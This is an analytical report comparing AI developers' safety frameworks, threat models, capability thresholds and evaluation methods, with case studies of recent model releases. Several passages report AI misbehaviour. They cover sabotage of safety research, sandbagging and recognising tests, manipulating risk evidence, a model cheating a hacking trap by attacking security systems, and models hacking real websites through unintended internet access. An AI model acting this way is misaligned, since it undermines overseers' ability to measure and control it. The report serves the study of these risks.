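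Documents also differ in how severe a harm must be to count, and changing this threshold can considerably lengthen or shorten a company's list of risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, sets the threshold at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

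Anthropic's criteria for choosing threat models are looser than OpenAI's. Anthropic looks for harms that are large and likely, sometimes by roughly estimating expected damage (the sum of each harm's probability times its size). AI must clearly add to the danger that other technologies already pose. The company gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging, unless it has a specific reason to think AI will change the pattern. It gives higher priority to threats that come with little warning and to threats where its work would also help against others.

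Both sets of criteria leave a lot to judgement, and OpenAI's may change when the company finishes rewriting its framework.

### What four taxonomies include

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and NIST's January 2025 draft. "Yes" means a company has set a threshold for the risk, or NIST names it as a misuse risk to manage.

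| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | NIST AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Loss of control | Yes, as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Partly, through Research Categories | Yes, as misalignment | Outside its scope, which is deliberate misuse |
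| Persuasion | No | No, removed in 2025 | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Not named |
| Sexual abuse imagery | No | No | No | Yes |

A company may still work on risks that aren't on its list. Anthropic has staff who watch for criminal use of its models in cyberattacks, and others who work on child safety. But a safety policy can require the company to delay a release because of a tracked risk, while it handles other risks through its ordinary product decisions.

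Most surprisingly, Anthropic leaves out cyberattacks. Mowshowitz calls the omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. OpenAI gives another reason to include them. A model that can hack well and work for long periods without direction might get past the company's own monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. By Anthropic's own criteria, a threat deserves more priority if work on it also helps against others, which seems to be true of cyberattacks.

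A severity threshold that counts only mass deaths or enormous economic losses leaves out sexual abuse imagery, which is already causing harm, but across many separate cases. NIST's draft covers current misuse as well as possible future disasters, and it names both child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do. The company dropped the category in April 2025, when its recent models had reached the "medium" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

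OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework because persuasion did not fit its criteria, given the framework's definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content and for an industry standard for such labels. It also said it would restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations.

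The obvious objection is that OpenAI stopped measuring an ability that was rising, and justified this with criteria it published in the same document. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* allowed the company to release a model rated medium, but not one still rated high after safeguards. OpenAI removed the category, and with it this restriction, before any model reached that level. The definition of severe harm is also almost enough on its own to exclude the category, because a campaign that swung a national election might kill nobody and cause no economic loss that anyone could calculate.

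OpenAI has since partly reversed the decision. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with election interference as an example. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to consider this risk, and the framework serves as OpenAI's public summary for the Code. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has set no tiers for it, though it has for the framework's other three risks. It argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand.

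OpenAI's argument supports adding monitoring, but not ending its tests. An influence operation depends on fake accounts, an audience and a way to reach it, and a test of one conversation measures none of these. However, monitoring starts only after people have access to the model, and it doesn't work on copies they run on their own computers. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, so at least one competitor thought the ability could be tested well enough to be worth a threshold.

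### Risks that are not on the list

Any fixed list of risks can omit a danger that nobody foresaw. A company that tests only for listed risks may then report low risk because it did not check for that danger.

Mowshowitz makes a sharper version of this point about Anthropic's work on misaligned AI. Anthropic describes eight ways in which a model might cause serious harm on its own, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or copying itself out of the company's control. It argues that each is unlikely or that its safeguards would probably catch it. Mowshowitz replies that this is weak evidence of safety against other routes to harm, because Anthropic knew the eight when it designed its defences. They could stand in for unexpected dangers only if they were like a held-out test set, which is data that researchers keep out of training so they can check a model on examples it has not seen. The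 list still has value, since a company that can't handle the dangers it has thought of won't handle the others.

The remedy for an incomplete list of risks is to keep searching for others. One of the five elements of OpenAI's 2023 framework was a continuing search for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. In version 2, OpenAI promises to review its tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant, and it has Research Categories for risks that it does not yet understand well. The EU Code requires signatories to assess four named risks and to look for others.

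NIST's draft gives more detail about what such a search involves:

- Before training, the developer studies "proxy models", models already in use with similar abilities. It collects evidence of how people misuse them and how well their safeguards work.
- It considers how far the new model may differ, and measures abilities more often during development if the forecast is uncertain.
- It may give experts early versions of the model to experiment with freely, without a set list of tasks.
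- It writes down why it thinks its threat profiles cover enough, and how it will add new ones.
- After release, it rewards outsiders who report flaws, and promises not to sue researchers who look for them in good faith.

Experts who experiment freely with a model can find things that a standard test would miss, but this work has no natural end point. Even if a developer reports how many experts looked and for how long, it can't show that they found everything.

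### The four parts of a threat profile

A threat model describes a particular way in which harm could happen, so testers have something more specific to test than a broad category such as "cyberattacks". NIST's version for misuse, called a threat profile, has four parts. NIST's draft recommends writing a list of these profiles before training begins.

The **malicious task** is what the attacker wants to do with the model, such as stealing a company's files. The task has to be specific enough for testers to build a realistic version of it.

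The **actor** is the person or group who would try to cause the harm. Their skills, money, motives and number all matter. One model ability may need several actor profiles, because a criminal gang and a government would use a tool for automatically finding software flaws for different purposes. For known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic considers people with a basic technical background. For novel weapons it considers, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The same answer from a model might greatly help someone with a basic technical background but be of no use to such a programme.

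The **way the model is used** covers the chain of tasks the actor must complete and how the model's abilities affect each one. The actor's type of access also matters, because a user of an online service has to get past its filters and monitoring, whereas someone with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards built into the model.

The **mechanism of harm** is how a finished task leads to harm for its victims. Stolen files, for example, harm nobody until someone sells them, publishes them or uses them to make threats. The amount of damage, and the measures that could reduce it, depend on which of these happens.

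### An example: extorting mid-sized firms

Suppose a small criminal group wants to steal data from mid-sized firms and threaten to publish it unless they pay. Its members have moderate technical skill and no government support. They use an AI model as an agent for some of the work and as an adviser for the rest. The harm includes the ransom, the cost of interrupted business, and the loss of privacy for customers whose records the group steals.

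| Step | How a model could help | What still limits the group |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | A lot: it can sort public information about thousands of firms | Very little |
| Getting in | A lot: it can write convincing messages and look for software flaws | The firm's defences, and the model's own safeguards |
| Finding valuable data | A lot: it can read and sort files much faster than people can | The time before the firm notices |
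| Taking the data | Some: it can write and adapt software | Limits on access and on outgoing traffic |
| Demanding money | Some: it can draft demands and translate replies | The firm's willingness to pay, and advice from police and insurers |
| Collecting payment | Little: it can give general advice | Identity checks, tracing of payments, and the need for accomplices |

The entries describe a typical case, and a real profile would support each with evidence. It would also compare the group's prospects with and without the model. Criminals can already buy stolen passwords and rent attack software, so a model adds less for a well-connected group than for a newcomer with no connections.

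Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent against at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. The model helped the criminal break into networks, decide which data to take and write ransom demands, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims out of it. A threat model that covered only traditional ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and sell the key, would have missed this case, as would a safeguard that detected only encryption software.

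### Why one strong ability may not be enough

A model that performs brilliantly at one step may hardly change the outcome, because most attacks need every step to succeed. If an attack has *n* steps, its chance of success is

*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>*

where each *p* is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have succeeded. The result can never be higher than the smallest *p*, and the step with that value is the bottleneck.

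For example, suppose an attack requires both a sound plan and a tightly controlled material, and a group has a 90% chance of getting the plan right and a 1% chance of obtaining the material. The attack then has a 0.9% chance of success. A model that makes the planning perfect raises this only to 1%, but a model that raises the chance of getting the material from 1% to 2% doubles it to 1.8%. A high score on a planning test is therefore weak evidence that a model adds much risk, while a small improvement at another step could add a lot.

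Bottlenecks can also limit the number of attacks. If the extortion group can handle only a few negotiations and payments at a time, breaking into twice as many firms won't double its income.

Developers set thresholds by considering which bottlenecks a model could remove. OpenAI defines its High level for cybersecurity by whether a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, because the company regards their scarcity as the main barrier. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. A model that opened a route requiring less expertise might not meet the threshold.

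An argument from bottlenecks can be too reassuring for several reasons. Attackers can avoid a difficult step, as the extortionist did by not encrypting anything. A model may also draw in people who would never have tried before, and more attempts will lead to more successes even if the new attackers are no more likely to succeed than the old ones. Bottlenecks also move as models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. For a criminal with unrestricted access to such a model, technical skill would no longer be the main obstacle to getting in. Most of the remaining obstacles would be in later steps, where police, banks and victims can act.

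### When there is no human attacker

A threat profile describes a person who wants to do harm, so it doesn't fit threat models in which an AI system acts against its developer's intent. NIST's draft leaves out such cases.

Anthropic calls one of these threats sabotage. In this scenario, a model with extensive access inside an AI company, government or other organisation uses that access to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For instance, it might secretly do poor work on safety research or corrupt the data that trains its successors.

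The likelihood of misuse depends partly on how many people want to cause the harm and what resources they have, while the likelihood of sabotage depends on the model's tendencies and how the organisation uses it. Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably complete complex technical tasks and people check their work closely, but highly plausible if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. A company can therefore raise the risk of sabotage by giving the same model more access or reviewing its work less.

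The two kinds of threat also call for different safeguards. OpenAI considers refusals, monitoring of use, and access only for trusted customers as safeguards against malicious users. Vetting customers doesn't help if the danger comes from the model itself, so the company also considers limits on what the model can access, oversight of its actions, and evidence that it follows human values and instructions.

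Misalignment is also harder to test for than human misuse. Testers can imitate a human attacker, however imperfectly, but most of the evidence about a misaligned model comes from the model itself. It might recognise a test and behave well, or hide an ability by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among its Research Categories. If it finds any, it plans either to use a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. AI Lab Watch welcomed version 2's attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but called the framework "totally inadequate", especially for misalignment.

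Developers also disagree about how much intent such a threat model should require. Anthropic's February 2026 report included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. According to Mowshowitz, the August report excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code and focused on intentional harm. He considers this too narrow, given the failures at OpenAI that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. He argues that the break-in itself could count as intentional, but that most of what happened was incidental damage by models pursuing other goals, including damage to OpenAI's training process. A threat model built around a scheming AI system could miss this kind of failure.

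### Checking a threat model against evidence

A threat model is a set of claims about the world, such as that amateurs lack a certain skill or that a firm would notice an intruder within days. Some of these claims may be wrong, and developers can check them in a few ways.

Incidents show what attackers and models actually do. NIST's draft recommends that developers compare their past predictions with the effects of models already in use, where they have the information. Predictions about rare disasters are hard to check this way because there are too few incidents. A company may also not notice its own incidents. According to Mowshowitz, models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. The company discovered this only in a large review prompted by the events at OpenAI. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it would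 regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, and announced new requirements for partners who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

Expert review can find a missing step or a wrong assumption in a threat model before any harm occurs. Anthropic tried this with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk from misaligned models as very low but not fully negligible. The company published an internal review and a review by METR alongside the report. METR (2026) later reviewed the automated-research section of the February 2026 report, and its updated review anticipated changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Review has limits because few people know enough about weapons to judge threat models that involve them, and experts from the same field may share blind spots.

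Uplift studies test whether a model helps with a particular step by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. They are better evidence about that step than an expert's guess, but a study of laboratory planning can't show whether participants could have obtained the materials or avoided the police.

Developers withhold some details because an attacker could use a good threat model of a weapons attack to identify the most important obstacles. NIST's draft recommends sharing threat profiles with the public and other companies, except for classified or highly sensitive information. In some cases, a developer might share details only with national security authorities. Anthropic removes material to protect public safety, trade secrets and privacy, and to meet legal obligations. It promises to disclose each removal from the public version of a Risk Report and to try to give a brief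 reason. In the public version of the February report, a notice that the company removed the material for public safety replaces an entire appendix. Readers can't judge whether a hidden threat model omits an important step, so they have to rely on reviewers who have seen the full text. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for such a review even when Anthropic's policy doesn't require one, but according to Mowshowitz it did not do so for the August report.

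## Capability thresholds and the tests that show whether a model has reached them

A threat model identifies the abilities that would help an attacker, but not how much ability is too much. Developers decide that by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they promise to add safeguards. Testing whether a model has reached the threshold has proved harder than writing it.

### Capability thresholds, red lines and compute thresholds

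A **capability threshold** describes something a model can do or help someone do, such as giving an amateur enough help to make a known biological weapon. METR defines it as a point at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Reaching a threshold changes the conditions under which the company may release the model or keep working on it, but doesn't ban the model.

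A **red line**, in the strict sense, is a limit that nobody should cross, whatever safeguards they have, though some people use the term for any capability threshold. OpenAI's Critical level comes close to the strict meaning. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, but it can continue once it has done so.

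A **training-compute threshold** is a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as 10<sup>26</sup> in California's law or 10<sup>25</sup> in the EU's. Lawmakers use it to decide which companies must look for dangerous abilities, although better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations. A capability threshold determines what a company must do after finding such an ability.

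None of these is a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself.

### From a threat model to a warning sign

Developers derive a threshold from the steps an attacker would have to complete. For its work on biological weapons, Anthropic consulted people with long experience in biosecurity. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), making such a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently involves at least one bottleneck. A model would give most of its help over a long time and many exchanges. Anthropic therefore worries about sustained help with the whole process, and much less about single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. A test for this threshold has to include long, practical tasks, because a quiz would only measure knowledge of such facts.

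Google DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of abilities needed to follow a path to severe harm. This definition makes the testers' job easier, because a model that clearly lacks one of those abilities can't follow the path, however good it is at the rest.

To test for a threshold such as "significant help for a novice", the developer has to choose tasks that stand in for the real activity and decide which results should cause concern. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls these tests "early warning evaluations" and the results that prompt a closer look "alert thresholds". A model should trigger an alert threshold if it might reach the critical level before the company's next full assessment.

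For example, suppose experts think that a model would have to solve 80% of a set of laboratory problems before it could replace a human tutor, and that models usually gain 15 percentage points between assessments. An alarm at 80% could come too late, whereas one at 60% leaves room for one round of progress and some error. If models start gaining 30 points between assessments, the company has to lower the alarm or test more often, and Google DeepMind's framework provides for both.

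When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level, involving outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. If the company decides the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the alert came too early, but the company could also change the threshold when the alert was warranted, and the framework gives no figures that would help outsiders tell which had happened.

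In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that tests fixed beforehand may miss new dangers, or that a model may reach their thresholds well before it has the ability that matters. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical to have the board approve each one. These are real problems, but a score fixed beforehand can constrain a company that would prefer to go ahead. If the company instead writes its argument after seeing the results, it can more easily fit that argument to the decision it wants.

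### The current wording at three companies

The table paraphrases version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's first column also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company and level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Known weapons:* significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain them and use them. *Novel weapons:* replaces scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists | No threshold | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
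| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process with laboratory tools and no human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Fully automates AI research: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
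| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Has already sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI abilities at a similar cost |
| Google DeepMind, Tracked Capability Level | Helps the same attackers enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | None | A level for stealth and awareness of its situation, at which the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control |

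Google DeepMind added the Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). When a model reaches one of these levels, the company applies safeguards and assesses the remaining risk, but it needs a full safety case only at the critical level. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new levels an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

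### Where the wording leaves room for judgement

These thresholds depend heavily on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "sufficient", most of which have no number attached. AI Lab Watch points out that OpenAI's High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices (one in 10,000) to make a weapon, or 100% of them. Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same results place a model at High.

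The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world where the best AI models are those from 2023. Help that the 2023 models could give would count as uplift at Google DeepMind but not under Anthropic's threshold.

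The cyber thresholds differ more deeply, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), because OpenAI's depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. The same model could therefore be High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's critical level. For example, if a model can automate break-ins but defenders use similar models to repair their systems quickly, the expected harm is lower even though the model's ability is the same. A threshold based on harm is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to test because a company must estimate how many attacks would happen and how much damage each would do.

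Anthropic has no cyber threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company once acknowledged in its policy that automated destructive attacks could pose serious risks, but it had not decided on an exact threshold. The 2026 rewrite of the policy removed this category of risk without setting one.

AI Lab Watch worried that OpenAI's High cyber level requires a model to automate attacks, although a model might make human hackers far more effective before it could replace them. The Critical level also seemed extremely high to AI Lab Watch. Less than a year and a half after publishing the Critical level, OpenAI found that a model had met it.

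Automated AI research has been the hardest ability to describe. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In version 3.0 of its policy, that could mean either that AI abilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, which wouldn't necessarily double the rate of improvement. Version 3.1 chose the first meaning. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a year and training methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

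Anthropic revised the threshold again in July 2026. The company decided not to count a case in which AI progress stays steady or slows but would have slowed far more without AI's help, because it aims to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The wording also allows the company to act on either an expected or an observed doubling.

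One of Google DeepMind's two capability levels for AI research applies only after a model has accelerated AI progress. Such a threshold is easier to verify, but it can't serve as a warning. OpenAI's Critical level for AI research includes both an early sign (a superhuman research agent) and a late one (the measured speed of progress).

### The order of testing

Developers usually start with tests that require few resources, then move to more demanding ones. The early tests rule out danger in weak models, so developers can reserve their experts for testing strong ones.

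**Automated tests** come first and may contain hundreds of questions or programming tasks that a computer can grade. AI Lab Watch describes OpenAI's plan to combine "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources to run, with rigorous but less frequent "Deep Dives". OpenAI's reason is that it now releases models too often to study each one at length. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For later versions, it looks at features such as size and general benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of its warning tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is better in ways that could undermine the earlier conclusion about risk.

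These tests are much better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model that can't explain why a laboratory procedure failed is unlikely to guide a novice through one. But a model that answers every question correctly may still fail to help a real novice who describes the problem badly and leaves out an important detail.

In **expert tasks**, specialists spend hours with the model on realistic problems, ask follow-up questions and notice mistakes that an automatic grader would miss. In cybersecurity, experts can give the model real software and see whether it breaks in. In biology, they mostly have to judge whether its advice would work, because they cannot carry out the dangerous procedure to check. Results also depend on who the experts are and how hard they try.

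**Uplift studies** come closest to measuring what the thresholds for novices describe. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with either the model or only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and give both groups the same harmless task, which requires skills similar to those needed for the harmful one. The difference in the groups' results is the uplift on that task.

Studies that compare people working with and without a model are slow, expensive and often too small. Suppose 2 of 20 people succeed without the model and 5 of 20 with it. The success rate has more than doubled, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time if the model made no difference. The developer couldn't conclude either that the model helps or that it doesn't. A larger study would take longer, and the developer might have a newer model before the results arrived.

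### How a low score can mislead

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't bring out its best performance. Trying to do so is called **elicitation**. Testers can ask the model to reason step by step, give it software tools and more time, or let it try many times and keep the best answer. A model that solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20. The 88% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can recognise a working answer.

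Testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Otherwise they can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability and miss a capability that an attacker could use by getting round the refusals. For this purpose, OpenAI trained "helpful-only" versions of ChatGPT agent, a 2025 model that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Even so, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal more.

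In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its own review had found some of its tests lacked basic techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several attempts. It thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models' capabilities, and it began tracking such gaps. Readers of the original test results could not have detected these problems from the scores.

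Even with good elicitation, testers measure only what they can get the model to do today. Attackers may have months to find better methods, and someone who obtains the model's weights can train it further. A developer therefore needs a **margin of safety** between the measured ability and the threshold. If a model scores 50% on a task and testers think attackers could add up to 20 points over the model's lifetime, they should compare 70% with the threshold.

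AI Lab Watch criticised OpenAI's second framework for omitting a safety margin below its capability thresholds. OpenAI acknowledges that one round of testing gives a lower bound, but it needs an upper bound to know how dangerous a model could become. AI Lab Watch also prefers a margin to rushed testing just before a launch, because a large enough margin lets a company test an earlier version thoroughly and still draw conclusions about the finished one.

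Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and a dangerous one. The company later found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. It replaced the number with informal estimates of future improvement and a general requirement to match the effort it expects from attackers. Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does, so it may use evidence of its own progress alongside tests.

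Low scores are also unreliable if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, although it can't fake success at a task beyond its ability. Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence about it, but the company expects such judgments to become harder. It warns in its policy that once AI can automate research, AI systems may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and that assessors should then carefully consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

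Tests of a model's behaviour have the same weakness. OpenAI built a trap in which models faced very hard or impossible hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in ordinary use, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, while Astra never did. Astra's result could mean that it is better behaved or that it recognised the trap. AI Lab Watch makes this objection to behavioural testing in general, because a scheming model could act badly so rarely that it never does so during a test.

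### How a high score can mislead

Contamination can make a model seem more capable than it is. If the answers to a test were in the model's training data, it may reproduce them without being able to solve similar problems. Developers can try to remove test questions from the data, but copies and discussions of them spread across the internet.

A model that browses the web can look up the answers during the test. OpenAI had this problem when testing ChatGPT agent and noted which results it knew or suspected were contaminated. Where it mattered, the company compared only models without web access.

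Whether a test should count answers that the model looks up depends on the threat model. A retrieved answer is not evidence that the model can work out something nobody has published. But if the concern is how much the model helps a novice, finding and explaining scattered sources may be the help that matters. The relevant comparison is then between novices with the model and novices with a search engine, which only an uplift study provides.

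New questions reduce contamination until they too appear in training data. Tasks with no known answer avoid it altogether. For example, if a model finds a software flaw that the software's developer didn't know about, it can't have memorised a published solution.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model Anthropic put under its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had started preparing with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was far enough below the biological and chemical threshold for ordinary protections but had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next flagship model stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

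Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks. Anthropic reported stronger results on tasks about acquiring viruses, more concerning behaviour in sessions with expert testers, and better use of tools. Some outside testers found that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold, so the tests could still show that one of the two models had not reached it.

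The tests did not establish whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections but wrote that it was still evaluating whether the model needed them and might remove them if it didn't. Its policy at the time required the higher standard if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Co-founder Jared Kaplan explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wanted to "bias towards caution" where it couldn't rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist.

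The tests did rule out the next level up, ASL-4.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, its first release at that level. The company wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the ability that defines the High level.

Some of the scores had risen sharply. On a test called World-Class Biology, the agent got four out of ten questions right, up from 1.5 for the earlier model o3, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. But the test is so small that each question is worth ten percentage points, and OpenAI warned that its usual method of calculating error margins can make results from small tests look more certain than they are. The agent's score was a reason to worry, but it couldn't show whether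 an amateur would succeed in a laboratory.

Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, acknowledged the lack of definitive evidence, and that another employee thought releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Outside experts supported the decision. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended it as a model for other developers.

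OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating, in nearly the same words. By then, the lack of definitive evidence had become a continuing problem that was not limited to one unusual product.

### Astra, August and September 2026

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a danger from Astra. On 1 September, it announced that it believed the model had met a threshold.

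A model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention. The second is to devise new strategies for attacking well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI began with ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but this didn't establish whether it had reached the threshold. OpenAI suspected contamination, and the test covers known flaws, whereas the first condition is about unknown ones. A perfect score also shows only that the model can solve problems as hard as the hardest one on the test.

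OpenAI then built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These flaws had been disclosed more recently, so Astra was less likely to have seen the answers. Astra succeeded in running its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and wrote far less text in the process. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had asked it to find and that V8's maintainers did not yet know about.

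The best evidence came from experts who had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that, when someone opened a file, broke out of the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws, so Astra could not have relied on memorised answers.

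This is much stronger evidence than either company had for its biology decisions, because testers can safely watch an attack on software succeed on their own machines, but nobody can do the equivalent with a biological weapon. But the announcement describes attacks on one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity. OpenAI had to infer that the ability would carry over, which is plausible for a model that succeeded against such difficult targets.

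A company has little reason to exaggerate a finding that delays its own product, although announcing unmatched hacking ability can also work as advertising. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company kept the Critical rating when it released the model two days later.

### What it means to act because a danger can't be ruled out

A developer that misjudges whether a model has reached a threshold may add safeguards the model doesn't need or leave out ones it does. Scientists usually assume there is no effect until strong evidence shows one, which here means treating the model as safe. A precautionary trigger reverses the burden of proof, so the developer adds the safeguards unless it has good evidence that the model is below the threshold.

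A company should add safeguards long before it thinks a model is probably dangerous if releasing a dangerous model without them is much worse than adding them to a safe one. Suppose that adding safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit, including the blocked questions of legitimate biologists, and that releasing a dangerous model without them causes an average loss of 100 units. If the safeguards work perfectly, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. If they prevent only half the loss, the threshold is 2%.

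But nobody can completely rule out a danger, so the trigger needs a standard for how much doubt is enough. None of the three policies gives a figure. Under the same wording, a cautious company could apply the strongest safeguards to every model, and a careless one could declare that it had ruled out the danger after a few weak tests.

It is also easier for a developer to act as if a model has reached a threshold when the required response is mild. Anthropic had its ASL-3 filters ready, and they covered only a narrow range of biology questions. Similarly, in February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold, but it still wrote the kind of report on misalignment risks that crossing would have required, because it did not want to rely only on subjective assessments. Writing a report is much less burdensome than stopping work, and it would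 take a case with a more demanding response to show how much a company's caution depends on the burden.

### When the tests run out

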